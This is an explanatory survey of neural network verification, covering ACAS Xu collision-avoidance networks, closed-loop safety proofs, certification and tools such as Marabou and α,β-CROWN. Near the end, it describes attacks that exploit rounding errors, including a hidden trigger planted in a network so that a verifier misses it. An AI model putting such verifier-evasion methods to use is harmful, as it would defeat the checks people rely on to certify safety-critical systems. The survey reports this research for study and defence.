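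By 2024 Reluplex was no longer a fast verifier, so the award is better understood as recognition of the research it started. In 2017 it was unclear whether anyone could prove exact properties of a network large enough to be useful. Researchers still build on the algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends it to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images.

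## ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance by neural network

Katz and colleagues took the networks for their Reluplex experiments from a project to shrink ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) for unmanned aircraft. Regulators require an older system, TCAS, on all large commercial aircraft, where it tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu advises turns instead, and engineers have demonstrated it in flight on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana.

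The standard version of ACAS Xu chooses its advisories from very large tables. The neural networks were an early attempt to compress those tables. They have since become one of the most popular test cases in neural network verification, and this research has shown that they can steer an aircraft into a collision.

### How the table is made

The aircraft that carries the system is called the *ownship*, and the other is the *intruder*. Once a second, ACAS Xu must choose an advisory without knowing what the intruder will do next. Its designers treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of the possible states of an encounter, the available advisories, the probability that each advisory leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each undesirable outcome. A near midair collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each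 other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a high penalty. Lower penalties discourage unnecessary alerts and sudden changes of direction.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out the calculation. Written in terms of costs, the score of advisory a in encounter s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

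Here C is the immediate cost and T is the probability that s′ comes next. The minimum means the system picks the best advisory from then on, and the factor γ gives later costs less weight.

Suppose a near midair collision adds 1,000 to an action's score and an alert adds 10. If staying on course has a 10 percent chance of leading to one, and a turn reduces this to 1 percent, then (ignoring γ) staying on course scores 100 and turning scores 10 + 10 = 20. The system chooses the action with the lower score, so it advises a turn. If the intruder is farther away and the risks are 0.5 and 0.05 percent, the scores are 5 and 10.5, and the system gives no alert.

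Long before any flight, a computer can repeat this calculation for every encounter in the table until the scores stop changing. In the air, the system only has to look up the current encounter and find the lowest score.

The table minimizes expected cost, so it leaves a small risk of collision when removing that risk would take too many alerts. Researchers compared the table of an earlier ACAS X version with regions they had proved safe. They found that parts of the table were provably safe, but they also found counterexamples.

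### From the table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
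| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | one of the five below |

The five advisories are *clear of conflict* (no turn is necessary), *weak left* and *weak right* (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and *strong left* and *strong right* (turns of 3 degrees per second).

A table needs an entry for every combination of input values, so each additional input multiplies its size. The original ACAS Xu table would have taken hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out to just over 2 GB, which is still a lot for avionics hardware that regulators have certified for flight. Julian, Kochenderfer and three co-authors trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Researchers later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, which run faster.

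Each of the 45 networks handles one of the five previous advisories combined with one of nine times until loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. The network passes the other five inputs through six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and outputs five scores. Each network has about 13,300 weights and constants, so at four bytes each, all 45 networks fit into about 2.4 MB.

The networks only approximate the table. Training penalizes an error much more heavily if it could change the advisory, but some advisories change anyway. For HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system that Julian and Kochenderfer modeled on an early ACAS Xu, the networks gave the same advisory as the table 97.9 percent of the time. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the table holds scores only for separate points, while a network varies continuously between them. Katz and colleagues note that the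 networks sometimes performed better than the table.

Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, or about 33,000 for each of the 45 networks. Even if every encounter supplied a hundred different inputs, each network would be tested on only 3.3 million, about as many as in a grid with 20 values for each of its five inputs. An engineer can in principle check every entry of a table, but a network can still give a bad advisory between the tested points. The simulated encounters also followed the statistics of real air traffic, so they are suitable for estimating how often collisions will happen but include few unusual combinations of speed and position.

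### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties that cover whole ranges of inputs. The times are totals for all the networks on which the search finished.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder more than 55,900 feet away and much slower | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
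| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | violated on 35, proved on 1 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching | Any turn | 42 | proved on all | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, flying the same way more slowly | Any turn | 42 | proved on all | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | proved | 5 |
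| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | timed out | none |
| 8 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation, intruder behind, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, ahead on the right, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
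| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, to the left | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 6 |

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but the team later judged the behavior acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so an ownship that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is ten miles away. This is a nuisance but poses little danger. The property did not account for this permitted bias, so the counterexamples exposed a fault in the specification.

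The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's for no good reason. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining the network. Property 7 covers every possible distance, direction and speed, a range too large for Reluplex to search within its time limit.

Some of the proved properties have little to do with avoiding a collision. Property 3 covers aircraft at most 1,800 feet apart, flying almost directly toward each other at more than 950 feet per second each, so they will meet in under a second. Even a strong turn would move the ownship less than 25 feet to the side in that time. Property 5 covers aircraft that are already within the 500 feet that define a near midair collision. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, later described such properties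 as "only sanity checks". An advisory system that passes them may still be unsafe, although any system that failed them would be badly broken.

### Local robustness

Another kind of property relates a network's advisories for different inputs. A small error in a measured distance should not usually turn "weak left" into "strong right". Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory at x and at every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. A single δ for distances, angles and speeds makes sense only if the engineer first rescales them to similar ranges.

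The team chose one network and five arbitrary inputs, and tested each input with values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the inputs, the network was robust for every δ tested. At the other two, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a point within 0.05 where the network gave a different advisory. The tests for each input took between about 18 minutes and 6 hours in total.

The robustness results are hard to interpret as measures of safety. Every network that gives more than one advisory must switch between them somewhere, so there are always inputs at which it isn't robust. The engineer has to decide how much robustness is necessary for each input. A network can also be robust and still give the wrong advisory, since the definition only requires the advisory to stay the same.

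Five points are also very few. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, described a way to cover larger regions. They took about 2.7 million inputs for which they knew the correct advisory and grouped neighboring inputs that had the same advisory. They then used Reluplex to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout the region around each group. It did in 125 regions, and in another 52 they could rule out only particular wrong advisories. They also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn although the aircraft was clear of conflict, and the developers confirmed that these were errors.

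One definition of global robustness requires that any two inputs within δ of each other produce scores that differ by at most a fixed amount, so there is no need to choose particular inputs to check. To verify this property, Katz and colleagues joined two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and had to search the whole input space. They succeeded only for small networks.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

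All the properties so far are open-loop, but collision avoidance is closed-loop. An aircraft in an encounter receives an advisory every second, turns, and so changes the input for the next advisory. A proof must therefore include equations for how the aircraft move.

Julian and Kochenderfer, with colleagues at the University of Michigan, began by using the equations of motion to work out where each advisory can be given safely. They then used Reluplex to check whether a network ever gives an advisory outside its safe region. This intermediate step turns a question about motion into a set of open-loop queries that a verifier can answer.

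Julian and Kochenderfer then followed the encounters themselves with a method called reachability analysis, which calculates every situation a system can get into:

1. Divide the space of possible encounters into small cells.
2. For each cell, use a neural network verifier to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere in the cell.
3. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin, for example those with the intruder at the edge of the sensors' range.
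4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. Mark all the cells that overlap this region as the next set.
5. Repeat step 4. If a marked cell contains a near midair collision, the proof has failed. If the set of marked cells stops changing without including one, the system is safe for all later time as well.

For example, suppose the intruder flies level, 200 to 210 feet above an ownship that is descending at 10 to 12 feet per second. The network advises a faster descent, and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 feet per second squared. Over the next second, the acceleration adds 6.1 feet to the descent. The intruder will then be 216.1 to 228.1 feet above the ownship, which will be descending at 22.2 to 24.2 feet per second. The program marks every cell that overlaps these ranges, even if only at a corner.

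The marked cells include every situation the real system can reach, but also some it can't, because the method marks whole cells and assumes that any advisory found in a cell could be issued anywhere in it. If no marked cell contains a collision, the real system can't reach one, but a collision in a marked cell may be a false alarm.

### Two proofs of safety

ACAS X was not fully public, so Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two systems of their own. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Both use networks with 125 ReLUs, fewer than half as many as the ACAS Xu prototype.

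For VerticalCAS, the analysis needed 653,600 cells and 52.5 million queries to ReluVal, a verifier that is fast on small regions, and took 5.5 hours of processor time. When the aircraft lose horizontal separation, they are still at least 390 feet apart vertically, and the set of reachable cells settles 29 seconds later without any near midair collision. Pilots do not accelerate at exactly the assumed rate, so Julian and Kochenderfer widened the permitted range step by step. The proof still worked when the acceleration could differ by 5 feet per second squared, though the smallest separation fell to 101 feet, one foot more than the limit, but it failed at 6 feet per second squared.

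The system also failed when the pilot could take three seconds to respond. Suppose the intruder is just above and the network issues an advisory to descend while the pilot is still following an earlier one to climb. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude, so the network switches its advisory back to a climb. By the time the pilot has responded to one reversal, the network may have issued another. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that prevents a second reversal, and the system was then provably safe with the delay. Verifying single advisories could not have revealed this problem, because each was reasonable when it was issued.

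HorizontalCAS was harder because turns involve more complicated geometry. The analysis divided the encounters into 74.1 million cells and ran 14.8 billion queries in ReluVal, which took 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The program checks positions only once a second, but these aircraft can approach each other by no more than 385 feet in that time, so they can't come within 500 feet between checks.

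The assumptions are narrow. The ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and turns exactly as advised, while the intruder flies straight at 185 feet per second. Relaxing the turn rates slightly made the proof fail. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts, and could prove safety when each turn rate differed from the advised rate by up to 0.2 degrees per second. The retrained networks issued alerts more often. They could not prove safety when the aircraft flew at equal speeds, or when the intruder's measured position had errors of up to 5 percent. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that no such guarantee is possible in general when the intruder is as fast and agile as the ownship, since it could chase the ownship down.

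### The prototype networks in a closed loop

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied reachability analysis to the ACAS Xu prototype itself. They criticized the earlier method for checking positions only at separate moments, and calculated them throughout each second instead. In their scenario, the intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 700 feet per second. They divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes, split the difficult ones further, and proved the system safe for 90.3 percent of the starting states. The analysis took about 12 days. In most of the difficult cases, the intruder approached from the front left or front right.

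The remaining 9.7 percent could contain real collisions or only false alarms. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used a method that can distinguish the two and covered every speed in the system's operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. Real conditions are much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these assumptions.

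Bak and Tran's first idea was to round the positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one without a neural network verifier. Their second idea was to work backward from the collision. They divided all near midair collisions into 1,267,200 groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings, previous advisory and vertical motion.

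For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following a given advisory. It then runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier positions and keeps only the positions for which the networks give that advisory. It repeats these steps, going back one second at a time. If no positions remain, no encounter leads to that group of collisions. If the program gets back to a moment when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

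Rounding can still create a false alarm, so the program replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, the program halves one of the rounding steps and tries again. Bak and Tran first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Even with these coarse steps, the program usually found a real collision within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

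### Four collisions

In the first encounter, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder approaches from the left at 1,113. The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that the system needs a longer range so that it can turn earlier. With the starting values they list, however, a weak left turn held from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet apart, so the networks had enough warning but advised a turn in the wrong direction.

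The second encounter is worse, because the system causes the collision. The intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, is already clear of its path. If the ownship flew straight, the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. Instead, the networks advise a long right turn that takes the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 feet. Bak and Tran note that designers usually judge such a system by comparing the number of collisions with and without it in many simulations. A system can do well by this measure and still cause some collisions.

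These intruders are extremely fast. A speed of 1,100 feet per second is about 750 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. Both encounters may therefore seem unrealistic, though they are within the range for which the designers trained the networks. A slower encounter is harder to dismiss. The intruder flies at 390 feet per second (266 miles per hour) and the ownship at 111 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. As it passes, the direction given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder's real position has hardly changed. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

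In the fourth encounter, even at 964 feet per second, the ownship ended up 498.5 feet from a faster intruder, just inside the 500-foot threshold for a near midair collision. For ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in about 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe. The proof doesn't cover the original networks without rounding. It also checks for collisions only once a second, while two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the danger zone in less than half a second. Neither weakness affects the collisions they found, because they replayed those on the original networks, and a collision at any single moment is enough to show that the system is unsafe.

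Bak and Tran also measured how easily random simulation would have found such failures. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, drawing the starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically, only about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision, so most batches contained none. In 150 million such runs, no ownship faster than 343 feet per second had a collision, although the backward search had found one at 964 feet per second. Simulation would therefore have shown that the system was unsafe, but not the full range of conditions in which it could fail.

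### Why the proofs and the collisions are compatible

Reluplex proved statements about single advisories. The ownship can receive fifty advisories in a row that satisfy all ten properties and still end up in the intruder's path, because none of the properties constrains where the ownship will be a minute later.

The closed-loop proof for HorizontalCAS covers whole encounters, but for different networks and only at one pair of speeds, with the ownship slightly faster than the intruder. When Bak and Tran analyzed the prototype networks at those two speeds, the rounded system was also safe. Most of the collisions they found involve a slow ownship and a much faster intruder, which the HorizontalCAS proof doesn't cover.

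Bak and Tran's result is also limited to the system they tested, the early set of 45 networks. It doesn't show that the standard ACAS Xu has the same faults. It also doesn't show that compression caused them, which would require comparing the networks with the original table on the same encounters. The jump from −180 to 180 degrees may be a weakness of networks in particular, because a network has to learn that two distant numbers mean the same direction, while a table can store any scores on either side of the jump.

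### Certification in 2026

Standards bodies write detailed requirements for avionics, and regulators accept them as a way to show that a product is safe. The American body, RTCA (2020), published the ACAS Xu standard as DO-386, which is 1,935 pages long and was still current in June 2026. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has published an equivalent standard, ED-275, and lists a draft revision with a target date of 30 June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments in March on a draft standard for another variant, ACAS Xr.

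GlobalSpec's catalog describes DO-386 as specifying ACAS Xu "at the prescriptive algorithm level", meaning that the standard sets out the algorithm itself as well as the performance the equipment must achieve. A manufacturer that wanted to replace the tables with networks would have to show that the result is equivalent, which is difficult under the usual methods of approval.

Clavière and colleagues explain why neural networks are hard to verify with the usual methods of aviation engineering. Engineers may have to show that a catastrophic failure has a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. They break down the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each part, until every piece of software has a complete and correct specification. Then they verify that the software does exactly what its specification says. A neural network usually has no such specification, only a set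 of examples. Even where engineers can write one, training doesn't guarantee that the network will meet it, so verification may fail because the network is wrong in places.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. In slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE also plans a report of supporting information for June 2027, along with one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

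EASA, the European aviation regulator, managed a two-year research project on the same problem with funding from the EU's Horizon Europe program. The project aimed to find concrete ways to demonstrate "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that engineers developed a learned component correctly. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) names collision avoidance as a promising use of machine learning but reports uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

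A hybrid design may avoid part of the difficulty. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes keeping the networks and adding a *safety net*, a small extract from the original table. Before the flight, engineers divide the possible encounters into boxes and use verifiers to check whether the network can give an advisory in each box that the table would not. If it can, they store the box and its table entries. In flight, a simple program checks whether the current encounter falls into a stored box. If so, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

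This solves the problem of the missing specification, because the table is the specification. The networks now have to be right only where the system relies on them. The stored boxes also take roughly a tenth as much memory as the networks, so most of the compression remains. Pagetti (2023), a researcher in Toulouse who also worked on the reachability analysis with Clavière, still included the hybrid design among her group's aims in November 2023.

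The method's developers demonstrated it only for aircraft at the same altitude and for one pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second, which they considered the worst case in most situations. Checking the 304,000 boxes for this case took the slower verifiers two to three days. The full range of speeds would require about 37 billion boxes. Many of them would be easy to check, but the unchecked boxes include the encounters in which Bak and Tran found collisions, with one aircraft several times faster than the other. The hybrid system also can be no safer than the table, because it is built to agree with the table.

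## Marabou and the progress of neural network verifiers

In 2019, Barrett, Dill, Katz, Kochenderfer and nine others released Marabou, a verifier written from scratch to replace Reluplex. Reluplex had relied on an external simplex solver, and constant translation between the two programs slowed it down, so they gave Marabou its own solver. Marabou also kept track of how a network's layers fit together, whereas Reluplex had processed its equations one at a time.

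Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe the second major version of Marabou in *Marabou 2.0*. Most of them worked at Stanford or the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and one also worked at the security company NRI Secure. The Stanford Center for AI Safety funded part of the work.

### Bounds and splits

A small network is enough to show Marabou's main parts. It takes two numbers and returns the larger one:

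y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂

If x₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs the difference and the sum is x₁. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is x₂. Suppose both inputs lie between 1 and 2, so the output cannot exceed 2, and an engineer asks whether it can reach 2.2. As before, b is the value that enters the ReLU, here x₁ − x₂, and f is the value that leaves it.

Marabou begins by simplifying the query. It removes variables that are constant or equal to one another, and it fixes the state of any ReLU that can only be active or only be inactive. To prepare for later splits, it adds a variable a = f − b for each undecided ReLU and requires a to be at least 0. Lowering the upper limit of a to 0 makes the ReLU active, and lowering the upper limit of f to 0 makes it inactive. A split therefore changes a single limit, while the early version had to add equations and recalculate the whole tableau. According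 to Wu and colleagues, this cut the running time of the simplex solver by more than half.

Next comes bound propagation, which means calculating limits for each layer from the limits of the layer before. The simplest method uses intervals:

- b is at least 1 − 2 = −1 and at most 2 − 1 = 1.
- f is therefore between 0 and 1.
- y is at least 0 + 1 = 1 and at most 1 + 2 = 3.

The limit of 3 is too loose to rule out 2.2, because f and x₂ never reach their maximums together.

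Marabou's default method, called DeepPoly or CROWN, keeps the limits as formulas. When b is between −1 and 1, the ReLU stays at or below the line (b + 1)/2. Replacing b with x₁ − x₂ gives f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and adding x₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, so y is at most 2.5. This is better than 3 but still not enough.

Splitting the ReLU into its two cases resolves the query. If the ReLU is active, y equals x₁, and if it is inactive, y equals x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the answer is UNSAT. Marabou calculates new bounds after every split. Wu and colleagues list seven methods for this, and the four that require the most computation need an outside solver.

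In the tutorial slides *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026) outlines a loop much like Reluplex's, in which the program satisfies the linear constraints, checks the ReLUs, and splits the query if any of them is violated. The main change is what the program does before it resorts to splitting.

### DeepSoI

Reluplex repaired violated ReLU constraints one at a time, and each repair could violate another constraint. By default, Marabou now uses a procedure called DeepSoI, named after the sum of infeasibilities, a standard idea in optimization. The procedure adds up the amounts by which a trial solution violates the constraints, then tries to reduce the total to 0.

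In the example, the linear solver requires only that f be at least 0, at least b and at most (b + 1)/2. It may therefore return x₁ = x₂ = 1.8 and f = 0.4, which gives y = 2.2, whereas the real network would output 1.8. A correct ReLU has either f = 0 or f = b, so the smaller of f and f − b, both 0.4 here, measures how far this one is from correct.

DeepSoI picks one of the two quantities and has the solver minimize it. Since y must be at least 2.2 and x₂ is at most 2, f can't go below 0.2. The other quantity, f − b, equals y − x₁, so it can't go below 0.2 either. Neither quantity can reach 0, so the ReLU constraint can't be satisfied and no violation exists. If the engineer had asked for 1.9 instead of 2.2, the solver could have brought f − b down to 0 with x₁ = 1.9, x₂ = 1 and f = 0.9, which is a solution.

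In a large network, DeepSoI has to make this choice for every ReLU and can't try all the combinations, so it changes some choices at random to look for a lower total. If it makes no progress, Marabou splits the ReLU that seems to have the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperformed the Reluplex procedure. This is plausible because the solver can adjust every variable at once to reduce the total violation, while Reluplex changed one variable at a time without accounting for the effect on the others.

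Marabou can also use several processors, in two ways. In split-and-conquer mode, it divides the query into parts and solves them separately. If there are ten or fewer inputs, it divides their ranges, and otherwise it splits on ReLUs. If a part takes too long, Marabou divides it again. In portfolio mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed, in the hope that one seed leads to a faster solution.

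Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

### Verifiers for graphics processors

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team now based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the field's annual competition every year from 2023 to 2026. It relies on bound propagation and splitting and, unlike Marabou, mostly does without a simplex solver.

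Propagating linear bounds through a network consists largely of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly. A GPU can also calculate bounds for many branches of the search at the same time. Simplex performs its pivots one after another, so it is much harder to speed up on a GPU. Solving a full linear program can give tighter bounds for each branch, but a verifier that handles far more branches in the same time can work with looser bounds.

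The Greek letters in the name stand for two refinements. For any α between 0 and 1, the line f = α × b is a valid lower bound on an undecided ReLU, but some slopes lead to much tighter final bounds than others. α-CROWN improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent, a method closely related to the one used to train neural networks. The program can stop at any time, because imperfect slopes make the bounds looser but not false. β-CROWN adds adjustable multipliers for the splits, so that the propagation accounts for which ReLUs are fixed as active or inactive in each branch.

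Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Marabou lagged considerably behind the GPU-based verifiers, especially on larger networks, and they planned to add GPU support. Marabou's strength is the range of questions it can answer. Users can combine several networks in one query, use more than ten kinds of nonlinear function, and constrain any variable, including hidden nodes.

### A job scheduler that rewards some lies

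This flexibility mattered for Decima, a program that decides whose job runs next on a shared computing cluster. Decima uses a graph neural network, which takes a set of linked items as input, such as the stages of a job linked by the order in which they must run. Decima set a record for how quickly a cluster completes its jobs, but a fast scheduler may still be unfair.

The researchers, Barrett and Wu among them, examined *strategy-proofness*, which means that no user can get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. To check this for a single user, an engineer can start with a job profile (a particular set of waiting jobs) in which Decima would run somebody else's job first. The engineer then varies the user's stated requirement over a range, keeps everything else fixed, and searches for a value that puts the user's job first. The result is SAT if some false value in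 the range would do this and UNSAT if none would.

ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging networks, is poorly suited to graph networks, so the researchers entered Decima's equations through Marabou's Python interface. Marabou worked out the layers from the equations and could still propagate bounds through them. It handled the original Decima rather than a simplified copy. Wu and colleagues report that the property held on the vast majority of the profiles examined and failed on some.

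The failures show that Decima is not strategy-proof. The successes are weaker than a general proof of fairness, because each covers only one profile and a real cluster may see a new profile every few seconds. They are still much stronger than ordinary tests, which could only try individual lies. Strategy-proofness is also an unusually good specification, because a user who loses a place in the queue to someone who lied has a real complaint. When ACAS Xu networks violated one of their properties, by contrast, the developers decided that the property was wrong.

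Another group used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. They joined several copies of the robot's network, one for each time step, and checked whether the robot could return to its exact starting state. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based searches had found none, and the researchers also observed them on a real robot. Isac lists among industrial uses a 2026 case study in which Refaeli and colleagues checked consistency properties of a wildfire detection system.

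### Rounding errors

All these results depend on the verifier being correct. Katz and colleagues warned that their soundness proof for Reluplex did not strictly cover the program's floating-point arithmetic. Most later verifiers have the same weakness.

Double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ gets 10¹⁶. It therefore calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. If a network contains a sum like this, its output can depend on the order of addition, and a verifier may use a different order from the deployed network.

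Two groups used rounding errors to attack the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Jia and Rinard adjusted images until the verifier could only just certify them as robust, then found changes of the permitted size that still altered the network's classification. Zombori and colleagues modified the network, adding a hidden trigger that depended on a rounding error and that the verifier failed to detect. They found that very small random changes to the weights disabled the trigger, but expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

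The second attack is more worrying for certification. Accidental rounding errors mostly matter for properties that are very close to failing, and an engineer can guard against them by requiring a margin. A margin helps much less against a supplier who has designed the network to deceive the verifier.

Verifiers can also give wrong results when nobody is attacking them. In a footnote to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report that Marabou's competition version was unsound on a set of vision transformers, networks that apply the architecture of language models to images. Marabou had passed these queries to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report no violation where counterexamples were expected. The competing α,β-CROWN team helped discover the problem.

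### Proof certificates

One remedy is to make the verifier output its proof, so that a second, simpler program can check it. Marabou's certificates are based on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are always non-negative numbers by which we can multiply them so that the results add up to an obvious contradiction. In the simplex example given earlier, the multipliers were 3, 2 and 1, and the sum was 0 ≥ 5. The verifier may need a long search to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

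A certificate for a whole query is a tree. Each split creates two branches, and each branch ends in a list of multipliers that proves it contradictory. The certificate must also justify any bounds that Marabou derived from the ReLUs. The checker confirms every step in the tree, so the user no longer has to trust Marabou's search.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 queries. Many of the other 67 probably needed no certificate, since only UNSAT answers require one and about a quarter of the ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition had violations. The certificates contained more than 1.46 million final branches, or about 13,000 each. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 percent of the branches, and an SMT solver handled the rest. Wu and colleagues describe the extra running time as mild.

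The restrictions on certificates are a bigger problem than their overhead. Marabou can't produce certificates in its parallel mode, a restriction Isac still listed in July 2026, so an engineer with a hard query has to choose between speed and a checkable answer. Certificates also cover only ReLUs and a few similar functions. They don't cover softmax, which transformers need, so they could not have exposed the 2024 error.

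Even a perfect certificate applies only to the network as a mathematical function computed with exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its numbers, and an attack like that of Zombori and colleagues exploits this difference.

### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Research groups and companies propose sets of queries. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

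The properties come in a common format called VNN-LIB. Each file describes a violation, and the tool reports whether one exists. The first version was a small subset of SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, which Barrett co-writes. That version could not express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. Strategy-proofness is such a property, because it compares the outcome of an honest statement with that of a false one. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes this restriction.

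Marabou came second in 2023. It solved 594 queries, compared with 721 for α,β-CROWN and 452 for NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University. It had the highest score of any tool that ran without a GPU. In 2024 the same version came third of eight, behind α,β-CROWN and the French tool PyRAT. Marabou hasn't competed since, though Wu helped organize the next two competitions.

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP in 2025, and one withdrew. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026, there were thirteen tools and 3,373 queries in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the queries, or 94 percent.

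A newcomer called Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Bak, who had earlier found the ACAS Xu collisions with Tran, created it with Doug Wehbe in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Vibecheck made no recorded mistakes, unlike several established tools. If a coding agent can help two people produce a leading verifier in two months, there will soon be many more verifiers than anyone can inspect line by line, which makes checkable certificates more valuable.

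The ACAS Xu networks give the clearest measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex needed days for some of the ten properties and timed out on others. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 queries about these properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Faster hardware explains some of this improvement but could not plausibly explain all of it.

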